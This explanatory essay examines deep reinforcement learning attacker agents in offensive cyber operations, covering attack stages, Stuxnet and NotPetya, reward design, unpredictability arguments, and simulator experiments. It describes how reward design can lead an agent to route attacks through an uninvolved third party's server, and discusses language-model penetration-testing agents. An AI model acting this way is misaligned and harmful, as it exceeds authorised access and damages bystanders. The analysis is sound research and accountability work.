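# Deep reinforcement learning in offensive cyber operations: unforeseen steps, audit and accountability

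## How a learned policy conducts a cyber operation

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose the actions that collect the most reward over time. An offensive cyber operation enters, disrupts or damages someone else's computer systems without their consent. Software trained this way for such an operation is given an objective and works out the steps itself, so the people who launch it may be unable to say beforehand what it will do, or afterwards why it did it. Most of the published research is described as penetration testing, in which the owner of a network permits someone to attack it to find its weaknesses. Hostile operations use largely the same techniques without the owner's permission.

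In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) built a simulated network of five to eight machines and marked two of them as sensitive. An agent starts at the edge of the network and has to gain full administrator rights on both, without being given a route. At each step it chooses among 96 actions, nearly all of which scan a particular machine, break into it through a vulnerable service, or raise the level of access already gained there. Simon and colleagues trained five agent designs, and three of them reached the goal in 15 to 20 steps on average, but in very different ways. One scanned first and then picked the exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that fitted what it had found. Another did no scanning and tried one exploit after another until something worked. Both had the same objective and scoring rules, so a supervisor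 who knew only those could not have predicted which behaviour to expect.

### The stages of an operation

Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020), in *Automating Cyber Attacks*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divide an operation into six stages:

- **Reconnaissance:** the attackers pick a target and find out about its people, machines and software.
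- **Weaponisation:** they find a technical flaw and pair it with malicious code.
- **Delivery:** they get that code onto a machine, perhaps through a deceptive email, an infected USB drive or a supplier whom the target trusts.
- **Command and control:** they set up a channel through which they can send the code instructions.
- **Pivoting:** they use the first machine to reach others, usually gaining more privileges on the way.
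- **Actions on objective:** they steal, encrypt or sabotage whatever they came for.

Real operations are less linear than this, as Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge. Any action between the launch and the final result is an intermediate step, and a single stage can contain dozens. Reinforcement learning research has concentrated on pivoting, where the attacker must repeatedly use incomplete information to decide where to go next. Command and control matters because it lets a human intervene during the operation. Attackers can do without it only if they trust the software to handle everything after launch.

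### Scripted automation and its surprises

Attackers automated their work long before machine learning was useful to them. In scripted automation, engineers write every rule. Buchanan and colleagues give the example of a password guesser. Engineers might program a scripted version to try dictionary words and replace "S" with "$", whereas a learning system would extract common patterns from a list of leaked passwords.

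Stuxnet, a self-copying program discovered in 2010, shows how much sabotage a program can carry out by following written rules. It searched for computers that controlled a particular kind of Siemens industrial equipment, and it made uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin too fast and for too long. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* of February 2011 concludes that the developers built in all the sabotage functions beforehand, because the key computers probably had no internet connection for receiving orders. The security company's analysts could also work out what the program did by reading its code. Symantec's separate analysis of an earlier version, Stuxnet 0.5, similarly found that the developers had no fine-grained control over the program, although it could fetch updates.

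Lawyers sometimes describe Stuxnet quite differently. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) offers it as a good example of a highly autonomous weapon, and its account of that category mentions both self-learning and the absence of human contact after launch. Stuxnet ran without human contact after launch, but it did not learn, since its developers had set its behaviour in advance. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it matters for reading the legal literature. There, an "autonomous cyber capability" is a tool that selects and carries out actions without a human approving each one, whether or not it has learned anything.

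Scripted tools have also had effects well beyond their targets. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 machines infected with Stuxnet, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Symantec called the wider spread "collateral damage" and thought the attackers might have accepted it in order to reach isolated computers.

NotPetya did far more harm. In June 2017 it entered its first victims' computers through the automatic updates of a Ukrainian tax program, spread on its own and irreversibly encrypted a part of the disk that computers need to start. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment of Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, and put the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost critical systems, including those for surgery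 and radiology, for about a week. CyberScoop, a trade publication, cited estimates of up to $10 billion in losses worldwide. The department's claims are allegations, and its announcement does not establish whether the officers meant the program to spread so far.

The Morris Worm of 1988 is a clearer case of surprise. According to Buchanan and colleagues, it disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours, apparently doing far more damage than its creator intended, and he had built in no way to control it. Twenty years later, Conficker instructed millions of infected machines to contact a single website on the same day, and the traffic brought the site down.

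Cyber operations had unforeseen consequences before machine learning. In these cases the authors wrote the rules themselves, but they misjudged, or didn't care about, the conditions in which the rules would run, such as how many machines were vulnerable or how one company's network connected to another's. A learned policy adds another source of surprise because nobody wrote its rules.

### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

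In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in a loop. The *state* is the full condition of the environment. In the simulator of Simon and colleagues, it includes each machine's operating system, the services and processes it runs, whether the agent has discovered it and what access the agent has there. The agent takes an *action*, the state may change, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number standing in for what the designers want.

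Simon and colleagues deduct 1 point for a scan and 3 for an attempt to break in or to raise access, which succeeds nine times in ten when the conditions are right. They made the deduction larger for exploits partly to represent the risk of detection and disruption. Full control earns 5 points on an ordinary machine and 100 on a sensitive one, but the scoring does not prescribe a path to the sensitive machines. A successful scan of the surrounding part of the network can also earn a bonus for each machine it uncovers.

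The agent's aim is to maximise the total reward over the whole attempt, which researchers call the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, usually a little below 1, determines how much later rewards count. A reward of 100 points twenty steps away is worth about 82 points now if γ is 0.99, but about 12 if γ is 0.9. An agent with the lower setting has much less incentive to lose points on a long series of scans before its first success.

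A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network or is derived from a network's estimates, so training produces a large set of numerical weights. Unlike Stuxnet's code, these weights contain no list of instructions for a supervisor to read.

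A *value function* estimates the return an agent can expect. V(s) is the estimate for state s if the agent continues with its present policy, and Q(s, a) is the estimate if it takes action a first. A machine that holds nothing of interest can therefore have a high value if it leads towards one that does.

Value-based training learns these estimates and then favours the action with the highest one. Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, describe Q-learning as the foundation of many of the methods they survey. After each step it corrects the previous estimate:

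Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the reward just received plus the highest future reward now expected. Over many attempts, the 100 points for a sensitive machine raise the estimated value of the earlier moves that made it reachable.

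Policy-gradient training adjusts the policy directly. The agent makes a batch of attempts, and the algorithm changes the network's weights to make actions with better-than-expected results more likely. Proximal policy optimisation, which all five designs in the experiment above use, also limits how much the policy can change in one update. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto choice for this kind of research.

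Both approaches need a great deal of training. Simon, Libin and Mees trained each of their agents for 5 million steps. That would be impractical on real machines, which someone would have to reset after every attempt, so researchers train the agents in simulators.

The formulas above assume that the agent knows the state of the network, but an intruder on an unfamiliar network sees only part of it and has to act on what it has found so far. This is called *partial observability*. In the experiment by Simon and colleagues, the result of a scan appears once in the agent's input and then disappears. A zero in that input may mean that a machine lacks a certain service or that the agent has never checked. To handle this, a policy needs some form of memory or, in the mathematical version, a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each state the network might be in.

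The most successful design kept a running record of everything the agent had discovered. It performed well after about 1 million steps, compared with 2 million for a design with a more elaborate memory and 4 million for the rest. Each action the agent chooses depends on that record, so the same policy can take different routes through two networks that look identical at first.

### Attacker agents and language-model agents

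In this field, "reinforcement learning" now refers to two families of systems that have less in common than the shared name suggests.

*Attacker agents* are small neural policies that researchers train in a simulated network to choose from a fixed list of actions. Simon and colleagues allow six types of action in *NASimJax*: four kinds of scan, an exploit and an escalation of privileges. They leave out defenders who respond, the timing of exploits and the theft of data to study how an agent finds a path. Such an agent can surprise its makers by which actions it chooses and in what order, but it cannot add new actions to the list.

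*Language-model agents* are large language models that act through software tools, for instance by writing commands. They learn from enormous amounts of text before they are given a hacking task, and their reinforcement learning may have been on other work, such as mathematics or programming. Some developers train them specifically for hacking. *Pentest-R1* (2025) presents a two-stage reinforcement learning method for penetration testing, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists it among several models trained with rewards that a program can verify. Pentest-R1's training material included capture-the-flag exercises, in which finding a hidden string proves that the solver has broken in.

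An attacker agent trained by reinforcement learning learns its goal from the reward during training, while a language-model agent can take a new goal in ordinary words at launch. The language-model agent also writes its own commands, so it may take a kind of action that nobody had listed.

Most research on deep reinforcement learning for cyber offence concerns attacker agents. When Buchanan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the technique might someday be a "game-changer", their examples were game-playing programs and agents that move through networks. The agents that reached real systems in the 2026 incidents were language-model agents. Because such a model can write its own tools, a result from an eight-machine simulator may not hold for it, and its behaviour is weak evidence about a policy with 96 options.

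### Anticipation, explanation and reconstruction

Calling a system's behaviour "unknowable" combines several complaints. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes whether a military AI system does what people expect from whether it does so for reasons people can understand. The first corresponds to *anticipation*, knowing before launch which steps an agent will or may take. The second corresponds to *explanation*, knowing why it chose a step. An investigator also needs *reconstruction*, establishing afterwards from records which steps the agent took. Any one of the three can fail even when the other two succeed.

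Simon and colleagues did not anticipate one minor result of their experiment. Four of their five designs scored best on networks of exactly seven machines. The researchers had full records, and they found a likely reason in the program that generated the networks. Its rules always put the seventh machine in the same place, so agents could learn to go for it when they needed a final target. This is a good explanation, though it is inferred from the scores and the generator's rules. People can also anticipate the result of an operation without anticipating the steps that lead to it. Under British military doctrine on unmanned aircraft, which Buchan and Tsagourias quote, an autonomous aircraft's overall activity should be predictable even where its individual actions are not.

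The behavior of the design that never scanned was predictable but hard to explain. Anyone who had watched fifty attempts could forecast that it would keep trying exploits in sequence, and the logs recorded every move. Each machine had four possible exploits, so trying them all lost 12 points, while two scans and the right exploit lost 5 (ignoring the occasional failed attempt). Brute force was feasible in such a small environment, but it was still the worse option. Simon and colleagues could only suggest that this type of network struggles with the kind of memory the task requires. In armed conflict, the lack of an explanation matters legally. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process with an inexplicable outcome can count as discriminating, meaning that it tells lawful targets from unlawful ones.

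Investigators may be unable to reconstruct an operation even when the tool has no learned component. Stuxnet's developers could foresee that it would copy itself to machines outside the target, and the code shows why it did. The evidence was also unusually good, because each copy carried a timestamped history of the computers infected before it. Symantec used 3,280 recovered samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations. The path to most of the roughly 100,000 infected machines is still unknown. A simulator can log every step, but on someone else's network a complete record exists only if the tool's builders arranged for one and it survives.

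## Theory: why the steps are hard to foresee

A supervisor who tries to forecast the steps of a learned policy faces four difficulties. There are too many possible sequences of steps to check one by one. The attackers do not know the target network before they enter it. The reward depends on results and does not specify how to reach them. Training stores the policy as numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules. Each difficulty has its own remedy, although people who call such tools unpredictable often mean all four at once. The first two also arise with ordinary scripts.

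### The number of sequences

Suppose a network has 50 hosts (machines) and an attacker agent can take 20 actions against each. The agent then has 1,000 choices at every step, so there are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible ten-step sequences. A computer checking a billion sequences a second would need about 30 trillion years to check them all. Even a very small network produces numbers of this size. The agents of Simon and colleagues had 96 actions and were about 15 steps from the goal, which gives about 5 × 10²⁹ possible sequences.

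Palmer and colleagues identify three open problems that cyber operations pose for deep reinforcement learning: large state spaces, large action spaces, and opponents that can learn to exploit the agent. They ask whether an agent can learn at all in such large spaces, but the size of these spaces would also make it hard for a supervisor to list everything the agent might do.

The count overstates the difficulty. Many sequences are impossible, since an agent cannot break into a machine it has not found, and many differ only in order. But even if order never mattered and the agent never repeated a choice, about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations would remain, far too many to list.

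A huge number of possible sequences does not make the actual one hard to predict. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines a coin that starts out showing heads and turns over once a minute. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of a hundred heads and tails, yet anyone who knows the rule can state the right one. The number of possibilities only rules out forecasting by examining each of them. A supervisor might still predict the steps by knowing the rule, or by running the policy and watching.

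### An unknown network

A policy responds to what it observes, so forecasting its steps requires knowing the network as well as the policy. In the mathematical model that Palmer and colleagues use, the target, not the agent, determines the probability that an action changes the network in a certain way and the probability that the agent then sees a certain result. Before they enter the network, the attackers have only rough guesses about both probabilities.

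The steps would be hard to foresee even if the policy were a single readable rule. For example, a script might check which of two services a machine runs and use the matching exploit. On ten machines, it can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different series of exploits, and someone who has read the script cannot predict which one will occur without knowing beforehand what each machine runs.

Defenders add to the uncertainty. Palmer and colleagues describe a situation with several players as a *partially observable Markov game*, in which the next state depends on what all of them do. Even from an exact copy of the target network, the attackers could not learn what would happen after an administrator notices something and disconnects a machine.

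### Rewards that pay for results

The reward creates a difficulty of a different kind, because here a supervisor may know the network perfectly and still overlook the step that matters. Take an agent that earns 100 for reaching the target and loses 1 for every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. It can reach the target in three steps through machines it has permission to use, or in two steps through a server that belongs to an uninvolved third party. The returns are:

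Permitted machines: −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × (100 − 1) = 78.29

Third party's server: −1 + 0.9 × (100 − 1) = 88.1

A well-trained policy therefore goes through the third party's server. This is not a malfunction, because the designers left the third party out of the reward even though they cared about it.

They can correct this by penalizing the agent for touching the server. The agent touches it on the first step, so the penalty has to exceed 88.1 − 78.29 = 9.81. But they can set this penalty only after thinking of the server, or of servers like it. A penalty for touching any machine not on a permitted list would cover cases nobody had thought of, provided the list is right and the agent can tell which machines are on it.

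The penalty needed to deter the shortcut also depends on the network. It must exceed 18.64 if the permitted route takes four steps, and 26.59 if it takes five. If a designer chose a penalty of 15 after studying the three-step case, the policy would avoid the third party's server there but use it on a network one step longer. The discount factor also affects the penalty needed. At 0.99, just under 2 is enough in the original example, so a technical training setting partly determines how much the policy gains from the shortcut.

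Partial observability makes this worse. Suppose the designers set a penalty of 100 for using an outsider's server, but only one in twenty servers that offer a shortcut belongs to an outsider, and the agent cannot tell which. The expected penalty is then 5, which is less than 9.81, so the policy with the best average return uses every such server it finds.

These calculations assume that training finds the best route, but it may not. One of the designs that Simon and colleagues trained kept trying exploits blindly, although scanning first would have brought a smaller penalty. A supervisor who works out the optimal route from the reward can therefore also be wrong because the agent has learned a worse one.

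### Weights instead of rules

A small policy network, with 100 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 96 outputs, has about 17,000 weights. These weights always give the same output for the same input, and anyone who has them can calculate that output exactly. If the policy draws its actions at random from the network's probabilities, its operators can make its choices repeatable by fixing the random numbers or always taking the most likely action.

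It is hard to determine whether any situation would lead a neural network policy to go through a third party's server. In a script, one line may be enough to tell. With a neural network, the obvious method is to try every combination of inputs, but a hundred yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Researchers have developed ways to check many inputs together, or to block some actions whatever the network recommends, but these methods also have limits.

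### Predicting success without predicting moves

All four difficulties depend on circumstances, and a smaller network or a better method of inspection would reduce them. According to a more general argument, an observer cannot predict the moves of a more capable agent, even if the agent's goal is perfectly clear.

The argument takes its name from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer. He recalled that when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying that nobody could write it. An author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making those moves.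 Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move, although they knew the program would choose moves aimed at winning.

As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its next action and more sure of the final outcome. This state of mind is called *Vingean uncertainty*.

An observer can make the same forecast of two programs' next moves and still expect very different results. In Arbital's example, the observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random from those same probabilities. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the observer missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

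When a capable attacker agent takes a step its operator did not expect, the step is likely to be a good way of earning reward. This is not reassuring if the reward doesn't account for effects on third parties.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. He says this confidence depends on the friend wanting him to catch the flight, planning well enough to get there and knowing the city. He had no need to add that the friend must stay on the road and not cut through somebody's garden, because a passenger can take that for granted with a human driver. Someone has to build the equivalent constraint into an attacker agent.

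It is also harder to be sure of a learned policy's goal than of Deep Blue's. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose its moves. The designers of a learned policy write the reward, and training then produces whatever behavior scores well on the training networks. In the experiment by Simon and colleagues, this apparently included a habit of heading for the seventh machine. Under Vingean uncertainty, we can predict that an agent will reach its goal but not the steps it will take. On a network built differently from the training networks, we may be unable to predict either.

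### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He argues by contradiction that people cannot predict a superintelligence in this way. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person can then make the same decisions, and so is as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof and calls unpredictability one of many impossibility results in AI safety.

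The argument's weak point is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as a program must be as smart as the program. This is plausible for a person working unaided, but it fails for someone with a copy of the program, who can run it and read off the decision without being any smarter. The conclusion is also only that no one can predict every decision exactly. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance.

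He supports the proof with two ideas from computer science. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether that program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's *computational irreducibility* is the claim that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them.

Neither Rice's theorem nor computational irreducibility prevents a supervisor from testing an attacker agent. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that never stop, whereas an attempt on a simulated network can be limited to a set number of steps, so anyone can run it to the end. Testing every possible network this way is logically possible but would take far too long. Irreducibility is, if anything, a reason to run the policy, since it means there is no shortcut to finding out what the policy will do. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld,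 who found that irreducible physical processes can be predictable when described more coarsely. Similarly, a supervisor who cannot name an agent's fourth exploit may still be able to predict that it will scan a great deal before it uses any.

### Whether the argument reaches a narrow attacker agent

An attacker agent is not a superintelligence, so the proof does not apply to it. But Yampolskiy extends the conclusion to narrow systems that outperform people, such as Deep Blue and the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose developers did not know every move the systems would make. For an attacker agent, the equivalent would be superhuman skill at finding routes through a network. The agent that tried exploits blindly lacked this skill, and its behaviour was easy to forecast.

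Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* allows an exception for extremely simple and closed domains, where people may already know the best play, which leaves no room for superhuman moves. Its example is tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. A small simulated network with a known layout is closer to tic-tac-toe than to chess. If each of eight machines is untouched, entered or fully controlled, there are only 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and a computer can search them all. A live network with unknown machines and active defenders is not closed in this way.

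Another explanation for surprise fits attacker agents better. Arbital points out that an AI can be less competent than people overall and still be unpredictable, because in a rich domain it may search among options that people have difficulty handling. An agent that makes many thousands of attempts in a simulator will try combinations that no human tester would bother with. Even a rather unintelligent agent can therefore surprise people, which conflicts with Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the observer and the agent.

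A system doesn't need much intelligence for its result to be predictable when its steps are not. A reader's comment beneath *Belief in Intelligence* raises this objection with the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict and the mechanism is easy to understand. Much of the uncertainty about a policy's steps on an unfamiliar network likewise comes from not knowing the conditions it will meet there.

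Arbital reserves the term *strong* cognitive uncontainability for an agent that relies on facts people do not know, so that they would not recognise its plan as good even if they saw it in advance. Its example is someone in the 11th century looking at a sketch of an air conditioner. Unlike a language-model agent, an attacker agent that picks from a list of actions written by its designers cannot surprise them in quite this way. They know what each action does, though they may not see what a particular combination achieves.

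### The British doctrine and foreseeable effects

The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine publication *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2, 2017) describes an *automated* system as one that follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. It describes an *autonomous* system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction" and chooses its own course of action. Only the second definition allows for individual actions to be unpredictable while the overall activity remains predictable.

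A trained attacker agent fits neither description. It has no predefined rules, and it has only a reward in place of the understanding of intent that the definition requires. That lack of understanding causes the problem in the example with the third party's server. An agent that understood its commander's intent would leave the server alone, and its individual actions could then remain unpredictable without much harm. The definition also overstates how predictable automated systems are. Robert Morris wrote the Morris Worm's rules and still misjudged what it would do.

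The sentence about overall activity was not based on experience, since fully autonomous weapon systems did not yet exist, according to the same publication, and Britain had no intention of developing them. The UK Ministry of Defence has since replaced the publication with *UK Air Power (JDP 0-30)* (2022). The ministry's more recent AI policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), emphasises "meaningful human control", which people are to exercise through whatever involvement suits the context.

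In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Haataja (2024) distinguishes steps from goals in much the same way. When a system uses machine learning, people set its goal but don't determine its exact low-level steps in advance. Haataja also argues that the expected effects of offensive operations are generally known beforehand, so states can design their tools to be lawful.

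This argument is reasonable for an operation against a target that the attackers have studied closely. Haataja's example of an offensive tool is Stuxnet, a scripted program. The argument is less convincing for a policy that chooses its own steps, because intermediate steps also have effects. To foresee the effect on the third party, an operator has to foresee at least which machines the agent will touch. Haataja also accepts that AI makes unpredictable or unintended effects more likely.

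### How much testing can recover

A policy whose weights no longer change can be easier to study than almost anything else in warfare. Its owners can copy it, run it on the same network a thousand times and count how often it takes each step. If it takes an unacceptable step in one attempt out of 1,000, then 3,000 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of revealing that step at least once. At 20 steps each, those attempts take 60,000 steps, about 1% of the 5 million that Simon and colleagues used to train each agent. Being able to run these tests is a strong argument against the claim that nobody can know what such a policy will do.

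However, the tests measure how often the step occurs on the test networks, and it may occur much more often on real networks if they differ. Testers also need a simulator in which the mistake is possible. A simulator that contains no third parties will never show an agent attacking one, however often they run it. And the results hold only for the version they tested, so they apply less and less to a policy that keeps learning after launch.

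Some uncertainty remains even when the testers know the target exactly. In Simon and colleagues' simulator, exploits fail one time in ten, so an agent that needs three exploits gets through without a failure about 73% of the time. Otherwise, it may take a different route. But the testers can run those cases too, so they can list the likely routes with a frequency for each.

Nobody can review 10³⁰ sequences of actions, but a team can review a list of 20 action types and remove any it would never accept. The team then knows which types of action the agent can take, even though it can't predict which ones the agent will choose. For many purposes, knowing these limits is more useful than predicting the agent's choices. If the list contains no action that encrypts or deletes files, the agent cannot choose to do either on any network.

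The list is weak because most actions are acceptable on one machine and not on another. For example, an exploit that is permitted on the target's server is forbidden on a third party's. A review of action types therefore needs a limit on where the agent may use them, and the limit works only if the agent or a separate check can recognise the boundary. An action can also do damage that its description does not mention, such as crashing a fragile machine.

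### Human operators improvise too

Human intruders adapt to what they find, as soldiers do, so nobody expects them to submit a complete list of commands before they start. Buchan and Tsagourias base their legal argument on the comparison with soldiers, who make independent decisions but still count as subordinates because they work within a system of command that limits those decisions. They argue that an autonomous cyber weapon can be subordinate to its commander in a similar way. If unforeseeable steps alone made a tool unacceptable, human operators would be unacceptable too.

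In one respect the policy is more predictable than a human operator, because it can be copied and the copies observed in the same situation, which no commander can do with a person.

But commanders do not rely on forecasting an operator's moves. They can say "keep away from third parties" and expect the operator to apply this to a server nobody mentioned. An operator who is unsure who owns a machine can stop and ask. Buchan and Tsagourias note that control over soldiers works through personal and institutional means, while control over a weapon has to work through technical ones. The designers of an attacker agent therefore have to express each restraint in the reward, in the list of actions or in a separate limit before launch. An instruction in ordinary words has no effect on a policy that does not take words as input.

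Different human teams would probably not all make the same odd mistake, but a hundred copies of one policy would make it wherever the conditions were the same, and much faster than a supervisor could react.

### Which senses of "unknowable" survive

Anyone who has a trained attacker agent's policy, the network and the random numbers can find the agent's steps by running it, so it is false that nobody could ever work out what the agent does. The argument from superior intelligence doesn't support that claim either, because it concerns unaided observers and agents far more capable than these.

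Nobody can know before launch the exact steps an agent will take on an unfamiliar network, but the same is true of a script or a human team. Learning adds uncertainty about behaviour that appears only rarely or under particular conditions. Supervisors cannot tell from the weights which unusual situation would lead the policy to do something unacceptable, and the reward may favour a route that the test designers never considered. They can reduce this uncertainty with more varied test networks and tighter limits, but they cannot show from a finite number of tests that none is left.

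Developers cannot reasonably be expected to state an agent's steps in advance, but they can be expected to state which actions it may take, on which machines, and how often it took each action in testing. They can supply all of this for an attacker agent. They cannot list the actions a language-model agent may take, so their statement has to rely on limits set outside the model and on the test results.

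None of these arguments concerns whether an agent's steps can be reconstructed afterwards, and they do not settle whether those steps can be explained. Yampolskiy himself treats unpredictability as related to unexplainability but distinct from it.

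## Experiments in simulated networks

Almost everything known about how attacker agents behave comes from simulators. A network simulator records facts about each machine and updates them after every action. Its developers choose which facts to include, and this limits what an agent can do, including any unexpected steps.

### What the simulators represent and leave out

Much of the research uses NASim, CyberBattleSim or CybORG, or a simulator derived from one of them. NASim (Network Attack Simulator) divides a network into sections separated by firewalls that let only some traffic through. In the version Simon and colleagues built for their 2025 study, only four facts about a machine can change during an attack: whether the agent has discovered it, can reach it, and has broken into it, and how much access the agent has there. Machines never crash or lose data. Exploits sometimes fail, but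 scans never return wrong results. The network has no ordinary users whose activity might confuse the agent, and no defenders.

This simulator accounts for detection only as part of the points it deducts for each action. An agent that tries fifty exploits on one server loses 150 points, whereas a real intruder who did the same might lose access to the whole network.

CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, focuses on moving between machines and gaining privileges, and leaves out most of the initial search for a way in. CybORG, from the same year, puts attackers and defenders in one network, so researchers could use it to study a learned attacker that faces a defender. But research on defence usually trains the defender against attackers with fixed strategies, according to *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew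 on a workshop of 25 specialists. In NASim and its successors, the attacker learns but has no opponent.

### The first experiments

NASim began as an honours project at the University of Queensland. Schwartz (2018) believed that *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* was the first study to apply reinforcement learning to automated penetration testing. Schwartz and the project's supervisor, Hanna Kurniawati, released the simulator under its present name in 2019.

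The main experiment used three network layouts, each with 16 machines, including two sensitive ones. The agent could choose from 96 actions, made up of one scan and five exploits for each machine. It also had a complete map of the network, which most intruders lack. Schwartz trained three kinds of agent on a laptop for two minutes per layout. The agent with a neural network made about 4,000 attempts in that time. Each trained agent then made 30 attempts, of up to 500 actions each, on the layout it had trained on.

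The neural network agent succeeded in every attempt. An agent that chose its actions at random succeeded in 40%, 53% and 97% of attempts, depending on the layout. A success rate therefore means little without a baseline, because 500 random actions are usually enough to succeed on an easy network.

The two agents differed much more in their scores. The two sensitive machines were worth 10 points each, and every action deducted 1 point. The shortest attack needed three exploits, so the highest possible score was 17. The neural network agent's best attempts scored 16 or 17, while the random agent's scored between −177 and −49.

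Schwartz calculated the highest possible score in advance, and the agents came close to it. This shows that they could find an efficient route, but it isn't evidence that they found one their designer hadn't expected. Schwartz judged the agents by their scores and did not compare their routes with a prediction.

With training still limited to two minutes, the neural network agent's performance declined rapidly on networks of more than 18 machines. When Schwartz kept the network at 18 machines and added exploits, the agent did little better than the random agent. Schwartz expected longer training to help with larger networks, but thought the growing number of exploits would remain a problem.

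### Memorised networks and learned habits

Schwartz tested each agent on the network it had trained on. Simon and colleagues measured how misleading this can be. They trained their best design, which keeps a running record of its discoveries, for 1 million steps in two ways, with five runs for each. In the first, the agent cycled through four fixed networks. In the second, it faced a newly generated network at every attempt.

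The agents trained on fixed networks averaged 195 points on those networks but failed badly on 100 networks they had not seen. The other agents averaged 167 on both their training networks and the new ones. Scanning a particular machine on a fixed network always gives the same result, so an agent can memorise a working sequence of actions and ignore what it finds.

A memorising agent is easy to predict on its training networks because it does much the same thing every time. A supervisor who had watched it only on those networks could be confident about its next steps there but still misjudge what it would do on other networks.

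Simon and colleagues also examined what their agents did, which is uncommon in this research. They collected 50 attempts from the best agent of each design, counted how often it used each type of action, and plotted one representative attempt step by step. Besides the brute-force agent, they found one that used what it had discovered to choose the right way of raising its privileges but still tried the exploits one after another. The agent without memory chose fairly evenly among all types of action, which the researchers interpret as uncertainty about what to do.

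The researchers consider only one of the five designs to have learned an optimal policy. This comes closer to measuring surprise than anything in Schwartz's thesis, since it shows that sensible rewards can produce habits the designers did not want. However, the researchers did not write down a forecast before training, so their results show how far the agents departed from good practice but not how often an expert would have predicted those departures.

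### Larger networks

A network of eight machines is very small. Simon and colleagues used their faster simulator, NASimJax, to train agents on networks with up to 40 machines and 640 possible actions. They trained each agent on the largest networks for 1 billion steps, 200 times as many as in the eight-machine study. They also removed some unhelpful options, such as exploits that did not match a machine's operating system and software. A real intruder would have to work out which options to rule out.

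Proximal policy optimisation solved only about 15% of the 40-machine test networks, and a variant of Q-learning solved about 37%. Simon and colleagues say that neither result amounts to a meaningful policy. The same generator, with the same settings, produced both the training and test networks, so the agents' failures were not due to facing an unfamiliar kind of network.

The choice of training networks strongly affected how well agents performed. Simon and colleagues gave agents a memory, trained them on densely connected networks of 26 machines, and tested them on networks of the same size but varying density. Agents trained on a random stream of networks solved about 19% of the test networks. Agents whose training kept returning to the networks where they still had the most to learn solved more than 90%. Both groups had the same actions and rewards. A supervisor may therefore need to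 know how developers chose an agent's training networks even to forecast whether it will succeed.

These percentages do not show which routes the agents took. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the solve rate does not measure efficiency, stealth or the quality of the attack path, so the study cannot show whether any route was unexpected. The solve rate also records nothing about a failed attempt except that it failed. On a 40-machine network, such an attempt may contain 500 actions, and the operator of a real tool would be responsible for those too.

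### Transfer to other simulators and emulated machines

A policy that works only in the simulator where it was trained has probably learned things specific to that simulator. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained policies in a simulator called CyberWheel and ran them in others without further training. The simulators describe networks differently and offer different actions, so they wrote a translation layer. The policy chooses only which machine to attack next, and the layer converts this choice into a specific action based on how far the attack on that machine has progressed. Part of the decision about each step is therefore made by rules that people can read, rather than by the neural network.

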